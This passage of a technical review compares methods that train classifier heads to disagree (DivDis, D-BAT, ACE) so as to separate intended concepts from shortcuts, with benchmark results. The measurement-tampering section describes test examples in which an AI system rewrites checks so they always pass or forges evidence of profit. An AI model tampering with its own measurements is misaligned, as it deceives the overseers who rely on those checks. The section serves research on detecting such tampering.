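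Lee and colleagues tested DivDis with four concepts. Each input was a collage of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object photograph. Any of the four parts predicted the label in the source data, but the parts were decorrelated in the target data. If they varied independently and evenly, each pair disagreed about the label on half of the target collages, and at least two parts disagreed on 87.5% of them.

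The table gives the accuracy of the best head on each part, along with the upper limit that Lee and colleagues report. Guessing would give 50%.

| Part of the collage | Two heads | Four heads | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Object photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two on every part, as expected, since two heads cannot represent four concepts. But no head learned much about the object photographs, even with plentiful decorrelated collages. Each photograph was only 8 pixels wide, but doubling the resolution did not help, and the four-head result was then 52.7%.

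The same experiment included an older method by Teney and colleagues, which makes models respond to different parts of the input. It compares the models on the training images, so it needs no decorrelated target data. With 16 separate models, it reached 58.4% on the object photographs, better than DivDis. In Lee and colleagues' implementation at the higher resolution, however, it learned only the handwritten digits. On completely correlated Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 33.4%, far below DivDis's. In these tests, doing without target data therefore worked only on very small images.

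### Labelled exceptions in the source data

A developer may have some labelled examples in which the concepts disagree, and these show which concept the labels follow.

Lee and colleagues varied the share of labelled exceptions to the correlation in the digit-and-photograph task, from none to the point where the source data had the same distribution as the target data. They compared DivDis with standard training and two methods that give more weight to difficult examples or groups. With no exceptions, only DivDis did better than guessing. As exceptions became more common, the four methods' accuracies became similar.

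In Marty and colleagues' compression model, the number of exceptions matters more than their share. Suppose that the source data contain m exceptions among N images, and that a classifier based on the shortcut is wrong on exactly those. If its confidence matches its accuracy, its errors cost

N × H(m/N) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The learner selects the intended concept once identifying the exceptions to the shortcut takes more bits than the extra bits needed to describe that concept. Ordinary Waterbirds has 240 exceptions among 4,795 images, which take about 1,400 bits to identify. Spreading the same 240 exceptions among ten times as many images would raise this to about 2,200 bits, so diluting them would not weaken their effect. If the number of exceptions also increased tenfold, identifying them would take about 13,700 bits. These figures describe an ideal learner,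 and a real network that sees exceptions less often during training may behave differently.

Daniels and colleagues used ordinary Waterbirds to test whether diversification still helps when the source data contain exceptions. The unlabelled data had a mix rate of about 50%. All heads trained on bird labels.

| Method | Birds, average | Background, average | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |
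| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |

ACE 0.5 and DivDis had much higher worst-group accuracy than standard training, so unlabelled data can still help when 5% of the labelled images are exceptions. Their scores are too close to rank them on this measure. ACE 0.1 was barely better than standard training, probably because its assumed lower bound was far below the true mix rate.

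Exceptions in the source data help a method find the intended concept but make the shortcut harder to learn as a separate concept. A head that classified backgrounds perfectly would get 5% of the source labels wrong, so the source loss pushes it away from that concept. ACE 0.5 learned backgrounds much better than DivDis despite this conflict. When Daniels and colleagues supplied background labels for one head, DivDis's accuracy on backgrounds rose from 72.9% to 92.4%. Background accuracy may not matter to a developer who only wants a bird classifier.

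With enough labelled information, a developer may not need decorrelated target data. Just Train Twice, one of the methods in Lee and colleagues' comparison, trains a network, finds the source examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. When researchers tuned each method for worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice reached 86.7% on ordinary Waterbirds and DivDis reached 85.6%. On ordinary CelebA, Just Train Twice reached 81.1% and DivDis 55.0%.

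Tuning for the worst group requires validation data with labels for both concepts. When researchers tuned for average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, while DivDis scored 81.0% and 55.0%. On a version of Waterbirds where the two concepts were completely correlated, Just Train Twice reached 26.5%.

These experiments do not vary the labelled exceptions and the target mix rate together, so they do not show how many unlabelled decorrelated inputs a given number of labelled exceptions could replace.

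## Estimating the share without labels

DivDis and D-BAT each work best near one particular mix rate, and ACE needs a correct lower bound fairly close to the true rate. A developer with a collection of new photographs doesn't know its mix rate, unlike researchers who build a benchmark and set the rate themselves.

A developer who can name both concepts can estimate the share by checking a random sample by hand. At a mix rate of 10%, about 20 of 200 photographs, give or take four, would have a caption that contradicts the face. But developers often don't know what the shortcut is, so they can't tell which photographs to count. This is the main reason to estimate the share from unlabelled data.

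### Reading the rate from ACE's held-out loss

Daniels and colleagues propose training ACE many times with different assumed lower bounds. After each run, the developer computes the loss on held-out source and target data. The developer keeps the highest bound that does not make this loss substantially worse.

In theory, the true pair's loss should stay flat until the bound passes the true mix rate. ACE's target term is an average over the selected photographs, so a larger quota does not raise it by itself. The loss rises only when the quotas exceed the supply of decorrelated photographs and aligned ones enter the selection. The table shows the target term for the true pair in the running example, assuming that both heads assign 99% probability to their answers.

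| Assumed lower bound | Share of selection that is aligned | Target term |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.04 |
| 15% | 33% | 3.10 |
| 20% | 50% | 4.64 |
| 50% | 80% | 7.39 |

A real curve would rise less sharply, because ACE trains new heads at every bound. Heads trained with a bound of 20% can learn to disagree on some aligned photographs, which lowers the target term. If those photographs resemble the source data, the source loss rises instead, so the total still works as a warning. The warning is weaker if the network can treat them differently from source photographs.

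Daniels and colleagues tried the procedure on four image data sets. Their grid varied both the total bound and the bound for the smaller of the two decorrelated combinations, so it could also detect an imbalance between them. The held-out loss gave a very strong signal on the two sets that join digits to other pictures, and a moderate one on the completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. They judged this from smoothed plots of the loss and gave no average error for the estimated rate.

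They also admit that they chose the cutoff for a "substantial" rise using knowledge of the true mix rates and test accuracy. They describe the cutoff both as the 20th percentile of the loss and as 20% of its range, which can give different answers. For the true pair's losses at bounds of 5%, 10% and so on up to 50%, both rules give a bound of 10%. If the grid continues to 100%, the range rule still gives 10%, but the percentile cutoff now includes the loss at 20%, twice the true rate.

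The procedure needs a full training run for every point on the grid. It also cannot distinguish between low mix rates such as 2% and 0.1%, because with batches of 64 and separate quotas, every bound below about 3% gives a quota of zero.

### Choosing a model without target labels

Developers also have to choose the weight on disagreement and decide when to stop training. Daniels and colleagues use the held-out loss for this too, always giving the target term a weight of 1 so that runs with different training weights are comparable. They checked how well this loss and the source loss alone tracked test accuracy on five data sets.

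| Method | Held-out source and target loss | Held-out source loss alone |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Tracks accuracy almost perfectly | Lower loss goes with lower accuracy |
| DivDis | Depends on the mix rate | Almost no relation |
| D-BAT | Depends on the mix rate | Tracks accuracy well |

For DivDis and D-BAT, the combined loss works well for selecting models when the mix rate matches what the method assumes. At other mix rates, it can favour the wrong heads. For example, at a low mix rate, a second D-BAT network that has learned to contradict the first everywhere may have the lowest combined loss. Daniels and colleagues got extremely poor results when they used the combined loss to select D-BAT models on ordinary Waterbirds, and they switched to selecting by source accuracy.

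Source loss probably works for D-BAT because D-BAT usually fails through too much disagreement, which also worsens its fit to the source labels. ACE's result may be reversed because ACE fails through too little disagreement. Two heads that ignore the target term and both learn the easier concept can fit the source data slightly better than heads that separate the concepts.

When the correlation is complete, source accuracy cannot reveal that a method has learned two caption classifiers, because they fit the source labels as well as the true pair does. Yet Lee and colleagues concluded that labelled source data are enough to tune DivDis. They varied its two weights on Waterbirds and measured source accuracy, target accuracy and worst-group accuracy on the target data. The three measures were clearly correlated, and CelebA showed a similar trend.

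The disagreement comes from the data. Lee and colleagues ran this test on ordinary Waterbirds, where 5% of the source images are exceptions. On such data, a perfect background classifier scores 95% and a perfect bird classifier scores 100%, but their worst-group accuracies on birds are 0% and 100%. A small difference in source accuracy can therefore indicate a very large difference on the target data. Without the exceptions, both classifiers would score 100% on the source data, so source accuracy could not distinguish them. A developer can still use source accuracy to detect when the weight on disagreement is too high, but not when it is too low.

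### Mixture proportion estimation

Statisticians have studied a related problem that does not involve training heads to disagree. In mixture proportion estimation, they have a sample from one population and want to know how much of an unlabelled collection comes from it. For concept disambiguation, the known population is the source data. If aligned target photographs have the same distribution as source photographs, then

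target = (1 − r) × source + r × decorrelated,

where r is the mix rate.

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) explains that even unlimited data do not determine r without a further assumption. In the running example, the same target data could be 90% source-like photographs and 10% from a new population, or 80% source-like photographs and 20% from a new population, half of which looks exactly like the source data. The usual remedy is to assume irreducibility, which means that the new population is not itself a mixture containing the source distribution. The new share is then the smallest one that can explain the data, here 10%.

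*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) reports that almost all existing estimators assume irreducibility or something stricter, and offers a correction that works under a weaker condition. According to *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026), we cannot in general tell from unlabelled mixtures whether irreducibility holds.

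Under complete correlation, however, irreducibility is a mild assumption. The concepts agree on every source photograph and disagree on every decorrelated one, so no photograph can belong to both populations. The greater risk is that aligned target photographs differ from the source data. Suppose that no target photographs are decorrelated, but 60% show smiling faces, compared with 50% of source photographs. The target data are then equivalent to 80% source data and 20% extra smiling faces, so a perfect estimator would give a new share of 20%. The developer could correct for this by estimating the shares of smiling HAPPY and unsmiling SAD photographs separately, since the source labels distinguish them, but there is no such simple correction for a change of camera.

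Incomplete correlation in the source data biases the estimate downwards. If 5% of the source data and 10% of the target data are decorrelated, the smallest new share that explains the difference is only 5.3%. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) covers a setting closer to this one, where two unlabelled collections contain the same two populations in different proportions.

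### Estimating the share from a classifier's scores

With images, the practical difficulty is the number of dimensions. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, reduce each input to a single score. Applied to the faces, their method would train a classifier to tell source photographs from target photographs, then score held-out photographs by how source-like they look. Let q_s, q_t and q_d be the shares of source, target and decorrelated photographs that score above some threshold. Then

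q_t / q_s = (1 − r) + r × q_d / q_s.

If a threshold excludes every decorrelated photograph, q_d is zero and the ratio equals 1 − r. The method looks for the threshold with the lowest ratio. It first adds a margin for chance to each ratio, because very few photographs pass a very high threshold. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) still uses this method to estimate a proportion needed in training.

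In the running example, suppose that 40% of source photographs pass the threshold. If no decorrelated photographs pass, 36% of the target data passes, the ratio is 0.90, and the estimated mix rate is 10%, which is correct. If 20% of decorrelated photographs pass, the ratio is 0.95 and the estimate falls to 5%. If the classifier does not distinguish decorrelated photographs from source photographs, 40% of each pass and the estimate is zero.

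The choice of network also affects how accurately the share is estimated. Garg and colleagues tested a version that alternates between estimating the share and retraining the classifier, using collections with half of the inputs from the known population. On CIFAR-10 photographs split into two groups of five classes, the average error in the estimated share was 2.6 percentage points with a ResNet-18 and 22.5 with a fully connected network. On film reviews, the average error with BERT was 0.8 points.

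An error of 2.6 points is small when the true share is 50%, but too large to tell 1% from zero. Garg and colleagues also varied the share, but they left out the CIFAR-10 and review collections with the fewest new inputs because every method gave trivial estimates on them. These collections correspond to low mix rates.

### Telling a low rate from zero

Blanchard and colleagues show that data can prove that some inputs are new but cannot prove that none are. Take any classifier that flags inputs as new, and suppose that it flags a share t of the target data and a share s of the source data. The new share must then be at least

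(t − s) / (1 − s).

If the classifier flags 8% of target photographs and 1% of source photographs, at least 7.1% of the target data are new, before allowing for sampling error. If the developer fixes the classifier in advance and tests it on 10,000 photographs of each kind, a standard margin for that error lowers the bound to about 4.4% at 90% confidence. With 1,000 of each, the same percentages would not rule out a new share of zero.

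No comparable upper bound exists unless the developer knows more about the distributions. For example, suppose one source photograph in a million shows a face in a diving mask, and the target data are identical except that such faces never appear. By the definition above, the target data are 100% new, because any mixture that includes some of the source distribution would also include diving masks. Yet a few thousand photographs from each would almost certainly look the same. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound can hold for every possible pair of distributions, except when the number of possible inputs is finite.

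*PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) describes an alarm designed to catch a chosen share of the inputs from unfamiliar categories. Its guarantee requires an upper bound on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the user has to supply from other knowledge. The theorem's worst-case requirement for coming within five percentage points of the target with 95% confidence is about 315,000 inputs in each of two samples if 10% are unfamiliar, and about 35 million if 1% are. In the paper's experiments, several existing estimators of the unfamiliar share gave usable results, although small shares and small data sets remained difficult.

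### How circular the estimates are

ACE's procedure estimates the mix rate from heads that have already learned to disagree, so the estimate is reliable only if they disagree on the right examples. As in the sunglasses example, they may instead disagree because of a feature that appears only in the target data. Suppose the mix rate is 10%, and 40% of target photographs but no source photographs show outdoor scenes. With the aggregated version of ACE, two heads that disagree only on outdoor photographs would have a low held-out loss at any bound up to 40%, so the developer would choose a bound four times too high. The developer could also choose a bound that is too low, because the loss may rise before the bound reaches 10% if the network cannot learn expressions well.

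Mixture proportion estimation is less circular, because the developer always knows which photographs are source data and which are target data. But the classifier still has to represent both concepts, because only the combination of a smile and the word SAD is new in a smiling SAD photograph. In the running example, a classifier that uses only captions would detect no difference between the two collections, because HAPPY and SAD are equally common in both.

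The method also measures the share of photographs that are new, rather than the mix rate. Under complete correlation, every decorrelated photograph is new, but a new photograph may be aligned, like a smiling HAPPY face outdoors. The new share is therefore at least as large as the mix rate. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee gives a lower bound on the new share, and that bound could be above or below the mix rate. It is a valid bound for ACE only if the developer can rule out other changes between source and target data. Daniels and colleagues suggest that future work use out-of-distribution detection to set the bound, but they recognize the same difficulty, since a detector could flag aligned inputs from a new domain.

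A few labels would remove the circularity. Suppose a developer takes the 5% of target photographs on which the heads disagree most, inspects 20 of them at random, and finds that expression and caption conflict in all 20. With 95% confidence, at least 86% of that 5% is decorrelated, so the mix rate is at least 4.3%. The check requires someone who can recognise both concepts, but seeing the photographs together may help them identify the shortcut.

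### Mixing losses according to the estimate

Benoit and colleagues suggest that an estimated mix rate could also determine the proportions in which to combine several diversification losses. No published work appears to have tried this. The closest may be *OOD-Chameleon* (2024), which predicts a suitable training algorithm from properties of a data set, including the estimated strength of its spurious correlation. It still predicted suitable algorithms for CelebA when it had to infer those properties, but it selects whole algorithms rather than combining diversification losses. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) instead removes the need for a separate unlabelled collection.

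Mixing the losses of DivDis and D-BAT would probably not help at low mix rates, because both reward too much disagreement if the labels are balanced. At mix rates between 50% and 100%, a mixture might work better in practice than either loss alone. It would not be proper, however, because D-BAT's term gives a fully confident true pair an infinite loss if even one target input is aligned. An estimated mix rate is easier to use with ACE, because the developer can set the bound slightly below the estimate.

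## Results on medical images, measurement tampering and other data closer to deployment

Researchers have also tried these methods on medical images, program code, written plans and a computer game, all of which are closer to real uses than captioned faces. The mix rate is unknown in most of these studies, and in the rest the experimenters chose it.

### Chest X-rays

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on their example of the collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and the chest drain, using CXR-14, a large collection of X-rays. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The last two columns count only the affected patients with a drain, or only those without one.

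| Method | All affected patients | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

Pseudo-labelling trains a network on its own predictions for the unlabelled images, with no reward for disagreement, so it indicates how much the extra images help by themselves. For patients without a drain, DivDis gained 0.020 over standard training and 0.016 over pseudo-labelling. Those gains are larger than the variation between runs, but the gap between treated and untreated patients only fell from 0.187 to 0.165. Overall accuracy rose more, from 88.3% to 93.4%, but accuracy can rise just because the classifier's threshold has moved.

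Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled images from the validation data so that half showed a drain. This sampling requires drain labels, which a developer who had not noticed the shortcut would not have.

It also doesn't determine the mix rate. A decorrelated X-ray shows either a collapsed lung without a drain or a drain without a collapsed lung. If Lee and colleagues sampled only patients with a collapsed lung, the half of the images without a drain were all decorrelated, so the mix rate was 50%. If they sampled from all patients, and 5% of those without a drain had a collapsed lung, the mix rate could have been as low as 2.5%.

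The natural share of decorrelated images is probably low too. The overall AUC is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of patients with a collapsed lung in each group, and the figures fit if about 60% of those patients in the test set had a drain. The other 40% are decorrelated. If 5% of all patients had a collapsed lung, those without a drain would make up only 2% of the images, although patients with a drain and no collapsed lung would add to the decorrelated share.

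In a clinic that sees only untreated patients, no image shows a drain, so the mix rate equals the share of patients with the condition. A drain detector would output "no" for every image. A constant output is statistically independent of any other, so the true pair of heads would have zero mutual information at any mix rate, which is what DivDis optimizes for. But every pair in which one head always outputs "no" also has zero mutual information, so the target term would not constrain the other head.

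### Tumour images from a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue. The classifier has to recognise tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training labels. With 455,954 labelled and 600,030 unlabelled images, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy. Lee and colleagues compare this with published results for five other methods that use unlabelled data. NoisyStudent did best of the five at 86.7%, and the other four scored between 67.7% and 77.9%.

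Pagliardini and colleagues ran D-BAT on the same task. Standard training reached 80.3%. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with unlabelled images from another hospital.

D-BAT's higher figure does not show that it is better than DivDis. Lee and colleagues (DivDis) and Pagliardini and colleagues (D-BAT, second run) both used the benchmark's unlabelled validation images, which the latter describe as coming from a different hospital than the test images. These runs give the closest comparison, 90.4% for DivDis and 88.8% for D-BAT, and the difference is within the variation between runs.

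The mix rate in these runs is unknown, because calculating it requires identifying the shortcut and labelling images by it, which neither group does. The shortcut might be the colour of a stain or some trace of the scanner, or standard training might rely on several weak cues. A score of 90% could therefore mean that a method works even when decorrelated inputs are rare, or that this hospital's images contain plenty of them. Part of the score could also come from training on unlabelled images, since NoisyStudent came within four points of DivDis without rewarding disagreement.

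The accuracies do allow a rough estimate of the mix rate. On the test hospital's images, the standard classifier is wrong 19.7% of the time and the D-BAT classifier 6.9%. Because there are only two possible answers, the classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so they must disagree on between 12.8% and 26.6% of the images. If the standard classifier used only the shortcut and the D-BAT classifier only the intended concept, the mix rate would lie in that range. But the standard classifier may well use a blend of the two. It would then get some decorrelated images right, and the true mix rate could be higher. Some of its errors may also be on images that are hard to classify for other reasons.

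The weight on disagreement is another indirect clue to the mix rate, though it can't serve as an estimate. Pagliardini and colleagues tried six weights for Camelyon17 and got the best results with the smallest, one millionth. They attribute this partly to the similarity between the unlabelled and training images, which fits a mix rate well below 100%. But they also found that large networks need smaller weights, which could be true at any mix rate.

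A demonstration with photographs of tanks also leaves the share of decorrelated data unspecified. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained a classifier on tanks in bright light and forests in dim light, then gave Aligned AI's method unlabelled photographs in which tanks and brightness were less strongly linked. The method produced a second classifier that recognised tanks. The two photographs on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to tell them apart. Leask and colleagues do not report how much weaker the link was, how many photographs they used, or how accurate the second classifier was.

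### Unlabelled data that do not match the test data

A developer may have to collect unlabelled data from somewhere other than where the classifier will be used. Pagliardini and colleagues simulated this with composite images, each made of a digit and a second picture. In one run, the unlabelled composites came from the same distribution as the test images. In the other, the second pictures were of kinds that appear in neither the training nor the test data. For example, the unlabelled set showed frogs and cats when the task was to tell cars from trucks (MNIST-CIFAR), and other clothing when it was to tell coats from dresses (MNIST-Fashion).

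| Task | Standard training | D-BAT, matching data | D-BAT, mismatched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| MNIST-Fashion | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On MNIST-CIFAR, D-BAT lost about two thirds of its gain over standard training. On MNIST-Fashion it lost about a seventh, perhaps because other clothes resemble coats and dresses more than frogs resemble trucks.

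The matching sets had a mix rate of about 50%, because the digits in the test images were random. The mix rate has no clear meaning for the mismatched sets, because a frog is neither a car nor a truck, so the intended concept gives it no label. A vehicle classifier would still label every frog, and if those labels were unrelated to the digits, it would disagree with a digit classifier on about half of the composites. The two kinds of unlabelled data can therefore have the same rate of disagreement between classifiers and still lead to very different results.

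### Disagreeing by telling the data sets apart

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails to produce diverse classifiers when it is easier to distinguish the labelled data from the unlabelled data than to learn a second feature. Suppose that the first network, h₁, classifies by the digit. The second network could then follow this rule:

- h₂(x) = h₁(x) if x looks like labelled data
- h₂(x) = 1 − h₁(x) if x looks like unlabelled data

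The second network would fit every source label and disagree with the first network on every unlabelled input. This would minimise both parts of D-BAT's loss, even though the second network had learned nothing about cars and trucks.

The mismatched composites make this rule easy to learn, because any picture of a frog must come from the unlabelled set. At test time, the second network is given cars and trucks again, treats them as labelled data and predicts from the digit, which is right half the time. The 58.0% result is close to that. The rule is harder to learn with matching data. Every digit and every vehicle appears in both sets, so a network can tell the sets apart only by which digit is paired with which vehicle, which requires recognising the vehicles.

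DivDis and ACE can use the same workaround, as in the earlier examples of sunglasses and outdoor scenes, and it requires no decorrelated inputs. So a developer who sees two heads disagree confidently on new data cannot conclude that the data separate the concepts.

Daniels and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a classifier from one kind of data to another. Training would penalise the distance between the network's internal representations of source and target data, so that the heads could not distinguish the two. Pagliardini and colleagues point to a limit of such methods. With coloured digits, a representation that keeps only the colour may look the same in both data sets, but it has lost the shape. The penalty also conflicts with the purpose of the target data. In the faces example, smiling SAD faces are one of the differences between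 source and target, so a penalty strong enough to remove every difference would remove that one along with any change of camera. This conflict would grow with the mix rate.

### Measurement tampering

An AI system trained on measurements of success may learn to interfere with the measurements. For example, a coding system might alter the tests its program has to pass. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text data sets for studying how to detect this, and Daniels and colleagues used two of them.

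In the first data set, Diamond, each example is a short program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault holding a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock of equal hardness, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. In the second, Stories, the language model GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. An auditor consults the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories, the system plans to forge the evidence instead of earning the money.

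Roger and colleagues call an example whose measurements are all positive a real positive if the outcome is real and a fake positive if it is not. The labelled data are simple "trusted" examples, in which the measurements always match the outcome. The "untrusted" examples are harder and include tampering. A detector has to score real positives higher than fake ones, and its AUROC (the same measure as AUC) is the share of real–fake pairs that it puts in the right order.

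The intended concept is the outcome, the shortcut is "all measurements are positive", and the decorrelated inputs are the fake positives. A real outcome almost always produces positive measurements, so the opposite combination is rare. Daniels and colleagues therefore had ACE look for only one kind of disagreement.

The designers set the share of fake positives in the untrusted data. In Diamond, it is 10%, or 2,000 of the 20,000 untrusted examples. Daniels and colleagues give about 10% as the rate for the untrusted data in general, but Roger and colleagues' figures for Stories imply just under 15%, or about 500 examples. ACE 0.1's assumed lower bound of 10% therefore equals the share in Diamond and is safely below the share in Stories.

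Daniels and colleagues compared ACE 0.1 and DivDis with two baselines. One is a probe, a small classifier on the network's internal activations, trained to recognise positive examples in the trusted data. The other predicts whether all the measurements will be positive. They also tested the best existing detector, a probe trained to recognise examples whose measurements contradict one another. Each result is an average over eight runs.

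| Method | Diamond | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing detector | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE 0.1 | Within 0.01 of the best | Below the best, far above the baselines |
| DivDis | Above the baselines, below ACE | Above the baselines, further below ACE |

ACE did well given that it ignored all measurements on the untrusted data, which the best detector uses. It might therefore still work against a system that never leaves contradictory measurements. Small differences in scores should be treated with caution, though, because Roger and colleagues had reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the same detector, and Daniels and colleagues suspect that slight differences in the starting network explain the change.

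The gap between ACE and DivDis is in the direction the theory predicts. In Diamond's untrusted data, the outcome is real in about 40% of examples and all measurements are positive in 50%. DivDis minimizes mutual information, which would be appropriate at a mix rate of 50% (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), five times the actual rate.

The trusted and untrusted parts of each data set differ in more than tampering. The untrusted programs use 76 kinds of action that never appear in the trusted ones, and the trusted stories are all in very simple English. Even an untrusted example with no tampering looks unfamiliar, so heads can disagree about it. Daniels and colleagues note that this makes false disagreement on aligned inputs more likely than in their image experiments. That added difficulty makes ACE's result on Diamond encouraging.

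Fake positives are rarer in the other two data sets. They make up 5% of the untrusted examples in the one about judging whether programs are correct, and under 3% in the one about properties of edited texts. Daniels and colleagues did not test ACE or DivDis on either. Roger and colleagues' own detectors did worse on both, but their networks also had trouble predicting the measurements there, so the low share of fake positives may not be the cause.

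Roger and colleagues also varied the proportion of fake positives in Diamond. The detector based on contradictory measurements stayed accurate over the whole range. Its probe trains on examples of partly failed tampering, not on fake positives, which helps explain this result. The relevant proportion for this kind of method is that of failed attempts, which make up 15% of Diamond's untrusted data.

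That supply may also run out in deployment, because training rewards a system for leaving no evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues expect some techniques to need a large number of fake positives, which would be a problem in a system already in use. They suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the system to tamper in a safer environment. The written examples would help the detector that learns from contradictions, because partial tampering leaves contradictory measurements, but they would not add fake positives or raise the mix rate. The trained copy could also produce fake positives, though these might differ from the tampering a deployed system would attempt.

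### A game in which the coin moves

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to an agent instead of a classifier. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. In the test levels, the coin can be anywhere.

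The ACE agent explored 50 levels with moved coins. It moved mainly right, saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each level and received no reward. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for each goal. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For a second agent, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the coin reward. This agent then practised for 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using only its own estimate of the reward.

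| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it more than half of the time, so the scores start from a high base. With 50,000 test levels, chance differences between levels are negligible. The extra practice may explain part of the gain, since the standard agent never practised on levels with moved coins. But it can't easily explain what Armstrong and colleagues describe in one level, where both agents passed the coin and the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the ACE agent went back.

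Armstrong and colleagues do not report how often the two rewards differed in the saved images, but the way the rewards are defined limits the share. In each level, one reward is 1 only when the agent first gets the coin, and the other is 1 only when it first reaches the right-hand end. The rewards can therefore differ at no more than two moments per level, or 100 over the 50 levels. If every recording lasted the full 50 steps, there were 2,500 moments, so at most 4% were decorrelated.

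The true share could be higher if many levels ended early, or if ACE's training treated several images around each reward as rewarding. It could be much lower, because the agent missed some coins and may rarely have reached the far end within 50 steps. ACE may therefore have succeeded on CoinRun at a lower mix rate than any in the controlled experiments, but only a count of the saved images could confirm this.

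### What follows for the required share

Diamond is the best evidence here that a method can work when about 10% of inputs are decorrelated. It uses a different kind of data from HappyFaces and a network that processes code instead of images, which makes the earlier results at that rate more credible. ACE ran on Diamond only at that rate, so the result doesn't show whether it would work at 5% or 1%.

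Diamond and Stories also suggest that the share of decorrelated inputs is not a sufficient guide. Stories has the higher share, yet ACE fell further behind the best detector there. This may be because Stories has only a quarter as many decorrelated inputs as Diamond, but the texts and the network also differ.

We can't infer a minimum mix rate from the medical results. DivDis's small gain on chest X-rays might reflect a low mix rate or the difficulty of seeing a collapsed lung, and its larger gains on Camelyon17 might reflect a high mix rate. Lee and colleagues used drain labels to balance their X-ray sample, and the same labels would let someone build unlabelled sets with mix rates of 50%, 10% and 1%. A program generates the examples for Diamond, so an experimenter could make fake positives as rare as they liked.

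## Rare decorrelated inputs under gradual distribution shift

The experiments above mostly give a method one fixed set of target data, but in deployment the mix rate can change over time. Decorrelated inputs may be almost absent at first and become common later, for example if an AI system discovers a way to tamper with its measurements and training rewards the tampering. The developer then has to decide whether to train on the first few decorrelated inputs or wait for more.

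### Ten months of photographs

Suppose a face classifier receives 1,000 photographs a month, and the mix rate rises by one percentage point a month, from 1% to 10%. The first month contains 10 decorrelated photographs and the last contains 100. Over the ten months, 550 of the 10,000 photographs are decorrelated, or 5.5%.

At the end of the tenth month, the developer could train on photographs from the latest month, from a longer period, or from a store of those on which an existing pair of heads disagrees. The table is based on a store that keeps the 1,000 photographs with the highest disagreement scores.

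| Target data | Photographs | Decorrelated | Mix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Last three months | 3,000 | 270 | 9% |
| All ten months | 10,000 | 550 | 5.5% |
| Store, perfect ranking | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |
| Store, scores 2.04 standard deviations apart | 1,000 | About 385 | 39% |
| Store, uninformative ranking | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |

The latest month has the highest mix rate of the unfiltered sets, which matters most for DivDis and D-BAT. It also lets ACE start sooner, because its mix rate passes 3.1%, the minimum for separate quotas with batches of 64, in month 4, while the full pool's passes it in month 6. But a large network could memorise the latest month's 100 decorrelated photographs, and the full pool has more than five times as many. The last three months are a reasonable compromise, with almost half of the decorrelated photographs and a mix rate of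 9%.

The store looks best in theory, and a mix rate between 39% and 55% would suit DivDis. However, its value depends on the heads used to select its photographs. If both heads rely on the caption, the store has no higher a proportion of decorrelated photographs than the pool and leaves out 495 of the 550. Even with a good ranking, the aligned photographs in the store are the ones that most resemble decorrelated ones. A developer who has room to store all 10,000 photographs should keep them and rank them again whenever the heads improve.

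### Gradual self-training

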